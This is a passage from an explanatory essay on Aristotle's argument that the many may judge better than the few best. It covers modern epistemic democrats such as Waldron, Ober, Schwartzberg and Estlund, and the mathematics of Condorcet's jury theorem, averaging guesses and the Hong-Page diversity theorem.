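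This is an attractive solution to a problem in Plato, but it goes well beyond what Aristotle says. Buekenhout objects that none of the five passages explicitly says that the king's rule benefits his subjects. They stress that denying him power would be unjust to him. The subjects might also lose out, since Vander Waerdt himself notes that, for Aristotle, citizens ordinarily acquire practical wisdom by ruling, and spirited men who can never rule are likely to rebel. He answers that a good education would redirect their ambition towards leisure.

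Another reading makes the king the extreme case of Aristotle's principle that justice distributes office in proportion to merit. If one man has all the merit that matters, he gets all the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls absolute kingship "a limiting case of aristocracy". This reading explains why the case comes up in a discussion of rival claims to rule. But proportion alone doesn't lead to absolute power. If one man had 900 units of merit and the rest had 100 between them, he should get nine-tenths of the power. He gets all of it only if his merit is beyond comparison with theirs, in which case there is no ratio to apply.

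Buekenhout thinks the limiting case is too slight a reason for Aristotle to discuss a godlike king in five passages. In his view, Aristotle wants to show that kingly rule differs in kind from political rule, against Plato's claim in the *Statesman* that a king and a statesman have the same skill. On this reading, a godlike king's rule would be justified, but his city would no longer be a political community. This fits Aristotle's remark that such a man is not part of the city, and all five passages contrast him with citizens who share power.

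Others take the passages as a warning. According to Buekenhout, Mary Nichols reads them as a reductio ad absurdum, because Aristotle describes the king as having an "excess" of virtue although virtue lies in a mean. Buekenhout replies that the same Greek word can mean "superiority". The dissertation *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics* makes a better case for the warning, describing Aristotle's defence of kingship as ideal theory that serves partly "to undermine the pretensions of actual or would-be monarchs". By saying what would entitle a man to absolute power, Aristotle gives citizens a standard for refusing everyone who asks for it.

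Aristotle had tutored one ambitious monarch, Alexander the Great. Nagle (2000), in *Alexander and Aristotle's "Pambasileus"*, argues that Aristotle's absolute king is a real king and not a theoretical construct. Buekenhout doubts that Aristotle saw the Macedonian kings this way, and notes that in Book V Aristotle mentions three of them, including Alexander's father Philip, among tyrants.

The sincere reading and the warning are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. Aristotle doesn't sound ironic in III.17 when he says that people should obey such a man, and his principles require him to say it. But he sets the conditions so high that, as far as he tells us, no living ruler met them. Even then the people would have to see the king's superiority for themselves and obey him gladly, so he could rightly take power only if the many judged soundly.

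## How have modern theorists of democracy rebuilt the argument?

Aristotle does not explain how the citizens' separate judgements become a single good one, and he says little about why people who disagree with the result should obey it. Political theorists since the 1980s have tried to fill both gaps. Most of those who build on III.11 are epistemic democrats (from *epistēmē*, knowledge), who believe that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach good decisions.

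### Votes as evidence

*Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015) traces the movement to a dispute with the American political scientist William Riker. In 1982 Riker argued that the idea of a popular will made no sense, because voting results are unstable and ambiguous. Suppose three voters must choose among three policies. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy wins, a majority prefers another, and the winner may depend on the order in which the chairman calls the votes. Riker concluded that elections are useful for removing officials but can't reveal a popular will. On that view, citizens would have something like Solon's audit of officials but no claim to judge policy.

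Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn answered that a vote can be evidence of what the people ought to do, much as a juror's vote is evidence of guilt. Joshua Cohen, who commented on Coleman's paper, set out what this view requires:

1. There is a standard of correct decisions, such as justice or the common good, that does not depend on how anyone votes.
2. Voters express beliefs about which policy meets that standard, rather than saying what they would personally like.
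3. Voters adjust their beliefs, partly because other people's beliefs are evidence too.

Under Cohen's definition, votes can be right or wrong, but the definition doesn't rule out Riker's cycle, since three people's beliefs about the best policy could form the same kind of cycle.

Aristotle accepts a standard that doesn't depend on votes, because he classifies constitutions as correct or corrupt by whether the rulers aim at the common good. He also treats citizens as judges, like the audience at a play. He never says whether the citizens change their minds when they hear one another, and the modern versions of his argument differ mainly over this.

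### An answer nobody brought to the meeting

Waldron, in *The wisdom of the multitude* (1995), named the pooling argument "the doctrine of the wisdom of the multitude", and epistemic democrats now discuss it under that name. He claims that discussion could lead citizens to a view that none of them held beforehand. In an invented village, for example, children are falling ill, and the villagers meet. One man has noticed that the sick families all draw water from the east well, and he wants to close it. Another knows that a tannery has begun to empty its vats just uphill, but he hasn't connected this with the illness and wants to send for a doctor. A third has no proposal but knows that the tannery could drain into a marsh instead. Once all three have spoken, the obvious course is to move the drain, an option that would not have been on the ballot if they had voted when they arrived.

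The example partly answers Risse's complaint that Waldron doesn't explain where the group's wisdom comes from. The villagers already had the three facts that lead to the conclusion, and someone only needed to hear them all. This works because their knowledge comes in pieces that other people can understand and combine, whereas ten weak chess players have no such pieces to exchange.

The argument is less successful at showing who should decide. An excellent man who stayed at home might reason better than any of the villagers and still miss the answer. But if he came to the meeting and listened, he would probably reach it sooner than they did. So the exchange of facts is a good reason for Plato's philosopher to hear the many before he rules, whereas Aristotle was trying to show that the many might have the final say.

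Waldron hoped that III.11 would help explain passages whose importance to Aristotle nobody disputes. One obvious candidate is *Politics* I.2, where Aristotle says that human beings are more political than bees because they alone have speech. Speech lets them make clear to one another what is useful and harmful, and so what is just and unjust. Sharing in these things makes a city. If people form a city by talking about justice, we would expect them to judge best by talking as well.

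Others doubt that III.11 itself is about discussion. Schwartzberg reports that Bernard Manin and others object that the passage never uses *sumbouleuein*, the standard Greek word for deliberating together. They infer that Aristotle meant people to pool information without debating it. A missing word is weak evidence in so short a passage, and later in the chapter Aristotle does give the free poor a share in "deliberating" (*bouleuesthai*). But if Cammack is right that this verb describes what silent listeners do before they vote, it doesn't support Waldron's reading either.

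Schwartzberg also asks whether the view is Aristotle's own or a common opinion that he is only testing. She adds that hardly any writer in the history of political thought defends epistemic democracy without reservations, so modern theorists who look for ancestors risk citing only the passages that help them. The warning is fair, but it applies less to this passage than to most, because Aristotle later uses the pooling argument himself to defend the people's right to elect and audit officials.

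### Can a whole city reason?

Wilson (2011), in *Deliberation, Democracy, and the Rule of Reason in Aristotle's Politics*, asks what it means to call a whole regime deliberative. A person can deliberate, but a city consists of speakers, listeners, councils and voters, and a good debate in one place may have no effect on a decision made in another. Wilson therefore seeks an account of "deliberative integration" that would connect judgements about the regime to what the individuals and smaller groups in it do. On his reading, Aristotle ranks regimes by how reliably they act on excellent common deliberation. Wilson calls this the rule of reason. He takes the comparisons in III.11 to support the claim that democracies may be best at integrating their citizens' deliberations.

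In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.9), Aristotle distinguishes good deliberation from guessing well, and he says that a man who arrives at the right action through false reasoning has not deliberated well. If a city had to meet the same standard, a correct vote would not be enough. An audience might give the prize to the better play only because those who misjudged the verse happened to balance those who misjudged the dancing. That result would satisfy someone who wants only correct verdicts, but not someone who wants the city to act on good reasons, since nobody's reasons led to the verdict.

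A large assembly may find it very hard to reach conclusions that are consistent with its own judgments. Imagine 300 citizens who agree that they should go to war if and only if the enemy is weak and the cause is just. A hundred believe both things, a hundred think the enemy is weak but the cause is unjust, and a hundred think the cause is just but the enemy is strong. So 200 believe the enemy is weak and 200 believe the cause is just, yet 200 vote against the war. Each citizen has reasoned correctly from what he believes, but the city as a whole has accepted both reasons for the war and then rejected it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The assembly could avoid it by voting on the two reasons and letting the conclusion follow, but then it would go to war against the wishes of two-thirds of its members.

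Wilson's reading has the advantage of explaining why Aristotle is so ambivalent about the many. If what matters is how well a city combines its citizens' reasoning, some popular governments may do it well and others badly. But the comparisons in III.11, such as the one between the many and a man with many feet, offer little guidance on how to combine that reasoning.

### Choosing whom to believe

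Ober (2013), in *Democracy's Wisdom*, gives the most detailed answer to that question. He finds in Aristotle, and in the way the Athenians made laws, a "middle way" between counting independent guesses and open discussion. He calls it Relevant Expertise Aggregation, and it has four steps:

1. The citizens divide the question into domains, the separate areas of knowledge that bear on it.
2. In each domain they hear experts whom they have reason to trust.
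3. They weigh the domains against each other.
4. They vote on the options, going by the reputations and arguments of the experts.

When people guess independently, each estimates the answer to the whole question, and somebody counts the results. This is quick, but someone must choose the options beforehand. In an open discussion anyone can propose a new option, but it takes a long time. If each of 6,000 citizens spoke for five minutes, the debate would last 500 hours. Ober claims that his method can set its own agenda and still finish in time. It also requires less of voters, who need only enough competence to tell a shipwright from a fraud, for example, without knowing how to build a ship.

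The method avoids the error that led the five spectators to choose the wrong play, because it accounts for how much better one option is and how much each part matters. In an invented example, a coastal town must either repair its old sea wall or build a new one. An expert in each domain scores each option out of ten.

| Domain | Weight | Repair the old wall | Build a new wall |
|---|---|---|---|
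| Safety | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| Cost | 30% | 8 | 5 |
| Fishing | 20% | 7 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 5.8 | 6.5 |

Repair is better in two of the three domains, so it would win a vote with one ballot for each domain. But the new wall has the higher weighted total, because the old one is much less safe and the town cares most about safety.

Now suppose the citizens ignore the engineer and mistake a contractor, who repairs walls for a living and speaks well, for the safety expert. He gives repair 7 for safety and the new wall 6. The totals become 7.3 for repair and 5.5 for the new wall, so the town wrongly chooses repair, and by a wider margin than the new wall would have won by if they had trusted the engineer. This happens even though the citizens have weighed the domains sensibly and done the sums correctly. If there are 1,000 voters and each follows the expert he trusts, the result depends on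 whether more than half of them trust the engineer. Their mistakes will not be independent, because one persuasive contractor can mislead hundreds of people in the same speech.

The result depends on the weights as well as the marks. If safety counted for less than about 39 per cent, and cost and fishing shared the rest in the same proportion as before, repair would win even with the honest engineer's figures. No expert in walls, money or fish can say how many lost catches a safer town is worth. The citizens have to settle that themselves, which gives them a real part in the decision. But it also means whoever proposes the weights can often decide the result.

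The Council of 500, which prepared the assembly's business, could have helped the Athenians find the right experts. It is the main example in an earlier book by Ober, which, as Schwartzberg recounts, argued that Athens succeeded largely because it organised knowledge scattered among its citizens. The city gathered information, gave people enough shared knowledge to coordinate their actions, and turned past decisions into rules for later ones. The council's members came from tribes that deliberately mixed people from different parts of the territory. They worked together for a year, then went home knowing many more people and what those people were good at.

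Herodotus describes an Athenian decision that shows how hard it can be to choose an adviser. Before the Persian invasion of 480 BCE, the oracle at Delphi told the Athenians that a "wooden wall" would save them, and spoke of deaths at Salamis. The professional interpreters of oracles took this to mean Athens would lose a battle at sea, and advised the citizens to leave Attica. Themistocles, who had earlier persuaded the city to build a large fleet, said the wooden wall meant the ships. He added that the god would not have called Salamis "divine" if Athenians were going to die there. The Athenians believed Themistocles, fought at Salamis and won.

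Themistocles was plainly the man to trust about ships, but the interpreters had better credentials on oracles, and the Athenians overruled them. We can't tell from the victory at Salamis whether the citizens recognised the better adviser or just preferred what he told them. In 415 BCE Nicias, an experienced general, warned them against invading Sicily, but they followed the ambitious Alcibiades instead, and the expedition ended in disaster. Thucydides says that people who disagreed kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming disloyal.

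Ober's method fits Aristotle's theatre, where different people judge different parts. But III.11 mentions no weights, and it includes the objection that only people who know an art can choose its practitioners rightly. Ober needs ordinary citizens to be able to choose experts well, and Aristotle gives little argument that they can. Plato, oddly, provides better evidence, since the assembly he describes in the *Protagoras* could evidently tell a shipwright from a layman, even if it recognised no experts in running the city.

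Schwartzberg raises another difficulty with the Athenian example. Athens shut out women and slaves, and its courts generally accepted slaves' testimony only if it was given under torture. Ober calls this a grave moral failing and accepts that it may have deprived the city of knowledge. But a traditional Aristotelian could say that Athens judged well because it excluded so many people, in which case its record would support aristocracy rather than democracy.

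### Equal judges instead of better ones

Schwartzberg thinks democrats should rely on the *Politics* for a different reason. Even if III.11 says that the many judge better together, she finds a more important argument in Aristotle's belief that citizens are naturally equal and should therefore rule and be ruled in turn (II.2). They are equal because they have roughly the same ability to do a citizen's work in the assembly and on juries. On this view, an ordinary man deserves a vote because he is as competent a judge as his neighbours, whether or not they judge better as a group.

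She builds a modern theory on similar lines and calls it "judgment democracy". She treats voters as judges and wants institutions that help them judge carefully, but she gives up the standard of correct decisions that Cohen required. One of her sources is Robert Dahl, who started from the principles that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration and that each adult is the best judge of his own interests unless compelling evidence shows otherwise. Dahl concluded from these that citizens are equally qualified to take part in decisions. His second principle is close to Aristotle's user argument, with each citizen in the position of the householder.

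Schwartzberg gives up the independent standard because reasonable people disagree about which decisions are correct. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, used the consensus of economists as his standard when he argued that voters make systematic mistakes about economics. But economists disagree about how to weigh the values involved, so a voter who rejects their advice isn't necessarily ignorant. Schwartzberg also points out that a government that bases its authority on good results seems to lose that authority when the results are bad.

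Some of III.11 fits her emphasis on equality. A threshold of basic competence would explain why Aristotle excludes multitudes no better than beasts, and why Solon's arrangement gives every citizen the same vote in electing and judging officials although few may hold office.

Schwartzberg's egalitarian reading fits the pooling argument badly. Aristotle says that the many may surpass the few best, a comparison he would not need if he were claiming only that each citizen deserves an equal vote. He also says that each of the free poor, "left to himself, forms an imperfect judgment" (Jowett's translation), which would be strange if their claim rested on individual competence. Unlike Dahl, Aristotle does not start from equality. He gives equal shares to people who contribute equally, and if a godlike man contributes incomparably more, the others lose their turn at ruling. Schwartzberg has found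 a good argument for democracy elsewhere in the *Politics*, but it can't replace the one in III.11.

Her theory also has an internal problem. She wants institutions that produce careful, reflective judgements, but if no decision is better than any other by a standard independent of the vote, it is unclear why the care matters. She could answer that citizens judge their own interests and can be wrong about them. But then there is something to get right, at least for each citizen, which raises the question of whether a whole city can get it right too.

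### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) answers Plato by denying that knowledge gives anyone the right to rule, so his argument does not rely on the many being collectively as wise as the experts. He agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which they are. He also accepts that it would be stupid to vote on a life-and-death medical question. But he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy.

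In Plato's *Statesman*, the doctor's knowledge is decisive, whether or not the patient agrees to the treatment. Estlund argues instead that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and that the doctor's skill is only a good reason for the patient to give it. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from somewhere else. In Estlund's sense, a government has authority when its commands create a moral duty to obey, which is more than having the final say.

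Estlund argues that a justification for political authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A man who believes that his race should rule the others will reject any argument for equality, but his view doesn't qualify, so his objection carries no moral weight. Many mistaken views do qualify. In Estlund's example, even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that he may force atheists to obey on the strength of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can be wrong about God without being crazy or vicious. In the same way, a philosopher might know what justice is, and citizens who reasonably doubted him would still have no duty to obey.

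One objection is that only true views should be able to defeat a justification, since anyone who cares about truth should ignore mistakes. Estlund replies that people who care about truth also want to know the truth about justification. If a justification must satisfy some people who are mistaken, then people who care about truth should accept that requirement.

Aristotle's test for a permanent ruler is close to Estlund's, but Aristotle asks whether anyone actually disputes the ruler's superiority, while Estlund asks whether anyone could dispute it from a qualified point of view. A demagogue who had deceived everybody might pass Aristotle's test and fail Estlund's.

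Supporters of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, have several replies. Schwartzberg reports that John Stuart Mill wanted to give extra votes to university graduates, members of the educated professions and people who passed an examination. Mill would have denied the vote to people who could not read or do arithmetic, or who lived on poor relief. He thought only a fool would be offended to learn that other people's opinions deserve more weight than his own. Richard Arneson, a modern philosopher, uses this remark to argue that people differ in their ability to reason about moral and practical matters, so nobody has a right to any share of political power, let alone an equal one, and democracy would then have to be justified by its results.

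An epistocrat can also apply Estlund's test to democracy. Mill was neither crazy nor vicious, and he rejected equal votes. If one reasonable objection defeats the rule of the wise, Mill's should defeat majority rule. A democrat might answer that somebody has to decide, and that equal votes at least don't require anyone to accept certain other people as superiors. The epistocrat will reply that someone whom an ignorant majority sends to die in a foolish war has more to complain about than someone who failed an examination.

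Much then depends on who sets the examination. When Mill published his proposal in 1861, no British university gave degrees to women, and few poor men could afford to study. His extra votes would have gone mostly to well-off men, who would have used them to decide taxes and wages. A labourer could reasonably reject that scheme, since he might agree that graduates knew more than he did and still doubt that they would use their knowledge for his benefit.

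Estlund still gives good judgement a role in justifying democracy. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a city could toss a coin between two candidates and save the cost of an election. Citizens would still have equal influence, because none of them would have any. People reject the coin because they expect citizens' opinions to be at least somewhat intelligent. Schwartzberg objects that if reasonable people disagree about which outcomes are just, they may also disagree about whether democracy tends to produce them. Estlund therefore still has to show that the many judge better than chance, though he doesn't have to show, as Aristotle tried to, that they can judge better than the few best.

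## When does mathematics favour the many over the few?

A group can combine its members' judgements by voting, averaging their estimates, having each member notice a different part of the question, or taking turns improving a proposal. Each method has its own mathematics, but with any of them the many can beat a few excellent people under some conditions and lose to them badly under others.

### Counting votes

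The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result in 1785. Theorists now call it his jury theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) places it and its descendants at the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy. It rests on three conditions:

1. The group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct however the vote goes.
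2. Every voter is equally likely to be right, and more likely to be right than wrong.
3. Voters are right or wrong independently, so one person's error does not make another's more likely.

If these hold, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and the chance of a correct verdict approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, that chance is

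P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), with one term for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If three voters each independently have a 60 per cent chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, a little more often than any one of them.

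Condorcet compared groups of different sizes but gave every member the same probability p of judging correctly. Aristotle compared ordinary people with better ones, so modelling his question requires a separate value of p for each group.

| Who votes | How often each is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 ordinary voters | 60% | about 98% |
| One expert | 80% | 80% |
| Five experts | 80% | about 94% |
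| Eleven experts | 80% | about 99% |
| 101 poor judges | 45% | about 16% |

The 101 ordinary voters beat the five experts, though each voter is a much worse judge than any expert. But the result depends heavily on how many experts they face. Seventeen ordinary voters are enough to match one expert, but matching five takes about sixty, and eleven experts do slightly better than all 101. Aristotle and his opponents sometimes speak of the one best man and sometimes of the few best, who are much harder to beat.

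The last row of the table shows what Plato would have expected. When each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong even more often, and larger groups do worse. A crowd of 1,001 people who are each right 45 per cent of the time would reach the correct verdict less than one time in a thousand.

Mixing good and ordinary judges can also do harm. If one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time votes with two ordinary people who are right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 74.4 per cent of the time, because the two sometimes outvote him when he is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best rule for independent voters gives each a weight that rises with his competence. The expert's odds of being right are 4 to 1, and each ordinary person's are 3 to 2. Three ordinary people who all disagree with him have combined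 odds of about 3.4 to 1, so the group should still follow the expert, but four have odds of about 5 to 1 and should overrule him. With weights like these, ordinary judges can improve the group's judgement without harming it, as impure food improves the mixture in Aristotle's analogy, but somebody must know how competent each person is.

### What happens when voters share a source?

The 101 voters reach 98 per cent only if they are independent. Suppose they judge for themselves on half the questions, and on the other half they all follow one source, such as a popular speaker, that is right 60 per cent of the time. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time. But the group is right on 98 per cent of the first half and 60 per cent of the second, which averages 79 per cent, well below the five experts' 94 per cent.

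Adding more voters barely helps. Even an infinite crowd would always be right on the half of the questions where voters judge independently, but right only 60 per cent of the time on the half where they follow the common source. Its overall accuracy would be 80 per cent, no better than a single expert's. The 101 voters lose their lead over the five experts if they follow the common source on more than about one question in ten.

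Experts have common sources too, and may have had the same teacher or read the same books. If the five experts also follow one source half the time, and it is right as often as each expert is, their majority's accuracy falls to about 87 per cent. They lose less than the crowd because each expert is a better judge, while the crowd got most of its advantage from its size.

A secret ballot doesn't make voters independent in the sense the theorem requires, because two jurors who never meet may still believe the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions other common causes, such as shared concepts and methods, or noise or heat that dulls everybody's judgement. Many later versions of the theorem therefore require only that voters be independent once such common causes are taken into account. This makes the independence condition easier to meet but the competence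 condition harder, because voters would have to be right more often than wrong even when the evidence is misleading.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version that avoids this by assuming only that voters tend to be competent more often than not. In their version, larger groups still do better but never become infallible. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80 cases out of 100, and each voter is right 70 per cent of the time in those cases and 30 per cent of the time in the rest. A very large crowd will get nearly all of the 80 cases right and nearly all of the other 20 wrong, so the quality of the evidence limits its accuracy. A few experts could do better if they had learned to tell when evidence was misleading, as we expect experts to.

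This also bears on whether Aristotle's citizens should talk before they vote. Discussion usually makes people better informed, but it also gives them more sources in common. Suppose a debate makes each of 101 voters right 70 per cent of the time, but half the time they all follow the same speaker, who is also right 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The majority will then be right about 85 per cent of the time. If the voters were independent and right 45 per cent of the time before the debate, this is a great improvement, because their majority was right only 16 per cent of the time. But if they were independent and right 60 per cent of the time, the debate makes the majority less reliable even though each voter has improved.

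Such doubts have divided even supporters of popular judgement. Estlund, though interested in how well the many judge, rejects Condorcet's condition on competence and calls the theorem too shaky a basis for democracy. The philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough for the theorem to apply.

### Noticing different parts

Condorcet's voters all answer the same question, whereas Aristotle's judges of poetry each judge a different part of the play. In a simple model that fits Aristotle's judges better, a question has ten parts, and an ordinary person notices each part with probability 0.1 and an excellent person with probability 0.9. The numbers are invented, and the model only illustrates what happens when people pool the parts they notice.

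Together, fifty ordinary people are much more likely to notice all ten parts than one excellent person is. Each ordinary person notices only one part on average, but the chance that all fifty miss a given part is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent, so together they notice all ten about 95 per cent of the time. The excellent person notices nine parts on average, but notices all ten only 0.9^10 of the time, or about 35 per cent.

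The many lose to several excellent people. Two excellent people together notice everything in about 90 per cent of cases, three in about 99 per cent, and five in almost all. In this model each excellent person is worth about 22 ordinary ones, so it would take about 110 ordinary people to match five excellent ones. As with votes, the many can beat one expert much more easily than a few who can make up for each other's oversights.

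The model favours the many by assuming that nobody imagines a fault that isn't there and that everyone believes whoever notices a real one. A real assembly also hears from people who are mistaken. If it guards against mistakes by accepting a point only when at least two people have noticed it, the fifty ordinary citizens cover all ten parts only about 71 per cent of the time. The five excellent people still do so more than 99 per cent of the time, because four or five of them usually notice each part.

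The model also gives everyone some chance of noticing every part. Adding ordinary people won't help if only people with training can hear a flaw in the verse. If only someone who has rowed in a warship can notice a part, adding one rower helps more than adding five excellent people who haven't.

### Averaging guesses

When people estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a harbour wall, they can average their guesses. An exact identity then relates the group's error to its members' errors:

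squared error of the average guess = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

The variance measures how widely the guesses spread around their average. The identity follows from splitting each person's error into the group's error plus the difference between that person's guess and the group's average. The cross terms cancel when the squared errors are averaged, because differences from an average always add up to zero.

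In each of these examples the true answer is 100.

| | Errors that cancel | A shared bias | One wild guess added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80, 90, 110, 120 | 110, 120, 140, 150 | 80, 90, 110, 120, 200 |
| Average guess | 100 | 130 | 120 |
| Average squared error | 250 | 1,150 | 2,200 |
| Variance | 250 | 250 | 1,800 |
| Squared error of the average guess | 0 | 900 | 400 |

In the first group nobody is right, but the average is exactly right, because two people guess too low by as much as the other two guess too high. In the second group the guesses are just as varied, but each is 30 higher, and averaging does not remove the extra 30.

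Since variance is never negative, the squared error of the average guess is never greater than the average squared error of the members. This holds for any group, however inaccurate its members are. But it compares the group only with its average member, and Aristotle needs the group to beat the best. In the second group, the person who guessed 110 has a squared error of 100, far lower than that of the group's average guess.

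Page has popularised the identity as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that accuracy and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. They can look like equally good ways to improve a group because lowering the first term on the right has the same effect as raising the second. Variety in the guesses helps only when it comes from errors in opposite directions. Adding someone who guesses 200 to the third group makes it seven times as diverse, but raises the average squared error even more, and the group's guess goes from perfect to 20 out.

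### Do diverse problem-solvers beat the ablest?

The groups discussed so far only had to judge. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, considered groups that must find a good solution, and they claimed that "diversity trumps ability".

Their main evidence is a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver was a simple search program with three different numbers from 1 to 12. A program with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checked the solutions one, four and eleven places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three was better. In a team, the first program searched until it got stuck, the next carried on from there, and the team stopped when no member could improve the result.

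Hong and Page compared a team of the ten programs that did best individually with a team of ten picked at random. Over fifty trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. The best programs tended to resemble one another, so they got stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page doubled both teams, the random team's lead shrank from about two points to about one, because the larger team of top programs was more varied.

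The programs differed much less in ability than Aristotle's many and few. In one typical run, the best program scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so the members of a random team were more varied but only slightly less able than the best programs. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how the many would compare with the few when their abilities differ greatly.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that all the solvers agree about which solutions are better and never move to a worse one. Its other assumptions are that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, that someone can always improve on a solution short of the best, and that one solver is better on average than all the others.

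Romaniega gives a small example that meets these conditions, shown here with names and marks out of 100. Each entry is the value of the plan that a person reaches from a given starting plan.

| Value of the starting plan | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average result | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Anna is the most able individual, but Ben and Clara beat her when they work together. Clara can improve the plan worth 25 and Ben can improve the plan worth 50, so they average 81.25. They would also beat a team of any number of people exactly like Anna, since all of them would get stuck at 50. Anna and Ben together do better still, and always reach 100. Anna and Clara do no better than Anna alone, because Clara can't improve any plan that Anna can't, and a different way of working helps only if it succeeds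 where the others fail.

Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes the benefit in problem-solving to combining people's tools, which achieve more together than separately. Aristotle needed something close to this when he said that the many come together. Risse complained that a group's ability beyond the sum of its members' came out of nowhere, but combining tools could produce it.

### Thompson's objections and the replies

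In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticised both the theorem and the simulation. She first gave a counterexample to the theorem, in which two solutions have the same value. A solver can then move from one to the other without improving anything, and the team may never reach the best solution. Requiring that no two solutions have the same value removes the problem.

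Her more serious objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Hong and Page assume an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. If we throw the die fifty times, the resulting team will almost certainly include all six. If we throw it 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers, they will almost certainly all be copies of the one best solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. So the theorem amounts to the observation that the whole group does better together than one member alone. She adds that an employer choosing among real applicants cannot make thousands of clones of each.

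Her point matters for Aristotle because the "group of the best" in the theorem consists of copies of one person. If the few best are good in different ways, as a general, a treasurer and a judge might be, the theorem does not apply to them. As with votes and parts, it is much easier for the many to beat several copies of one expert than several different experts.

Thompson also denied that the simulation had anything to do with diversity. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve a search. When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She said the measure could equally be called "hostility", since it only records how far two solvers disagree, and that nobody would take the results as a reason for companies to hire people who hate each other.

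*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), a reply to Thompson, calls her criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, and says they arise from not appreciating how social scientists use mathematics. But it accepts that her discussion of randomness is valuable.

Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation to test the question in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Random teams of nine beat the best nine on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 random landscapes, their term for the arrangements of values. They also found an explanation for Thompson's result. Hong and Page's measure compares numbers position by position, so it treats programs with the numbers 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although both look ahead by the same three distances. Teams that Grim and colleagues built to cover as many different numbers as possible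 did significantly better than random ones. This is good evidence that variety, not randomness as such, explains the result.

But they also found that the best programs were lucky rather than expert, because on random landscapes success on one problem did not predict success on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Skill then carried over between problems, as we expect of an expert, and beyond a certain smoothness the teams of the best won. Their lead was small, and it disappeared when the programs could choose from a much larger range of numbers. Variety therefore helps most when the problem has little pattern for an expert to learn, or when there are many more possible methods than a few experts would use.

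Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes more sceptically that although diversity may sometimes beat ability, Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

### Landemore's argument for democracy

Hélène Landemore built an argument for popular government around these results in *Democratic Reason* (2013). A larger group of citizens will usually contain more ways of seeing a problem. If this variety matters more than individual ability, then including everyone should produce better decisions than leaving them to a council of experts, even though each expert is cleverer than most citizens. Landemore calls the step from variety to numbers "Numbers Trump Ability". It would explain why pooling many people's judgements works, which Aristotle did not explain himself.

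Her argument has an advantage over Condorcet's because it gives discussion a role. Citizens can build on each other's proposals, as the villagers did when they worked out that the tannery was poisoning their well. But the theorem is hard to apply to a real city. Romaniega points out that under its assumptions the random group always reaches the right solution unanimously, which no real assembly does. The solvers also have to agree about what counts as an improvement, and citizens who disagree about whether a safer harbour is worth higher taxes will not.

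Romaniega argues that ability matters so much in Landemore's "Numbers Trump Ability" result that, properly applied, it would support a version of epistocracy. He also proves a rival theorem, without clones, in which ability beats diversity. Like Hong and Page's theorem, his depends on its own assumptions, so neither can settle how a city should govern itself. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues also criticise the use of Hong and Page's results in the dispute between democracy and rule by experts.

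Hong and Page's theorem also fails to cover some of the powers that Aristotle gives the many, because it cannot apply to a choice between two options, such as whether to convict an official. Suppose the official is innocent. The theorem assumes that somebody can improve on the wrong verdict, so at least one juror must be able to move from "guilty" to "innocent". It also assumes that nobody moves to a worse answer, so that juror will stay at "innocent" if he starts there. He therefore finds the right answer from every starting point, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that nobody can. Condorcet's theorem suits an audit that ends in a verdict, and Hong and Page's suits an assembly that has to draft a law or plan a campaign.

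### What if voters are wrong in the same direction?

All these results allow voters to make many mistakes, as long as the mistakes are of the right kind. Optimists sometimes argue that a mostly ignorant electorate can choose well. Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 100 know the right answer and 900 guess by tossing a coin. The guesses roughly cancel out, with about 450 on each side, so the informed voters decide the result and the right answer wins by about 550 votes to 450.

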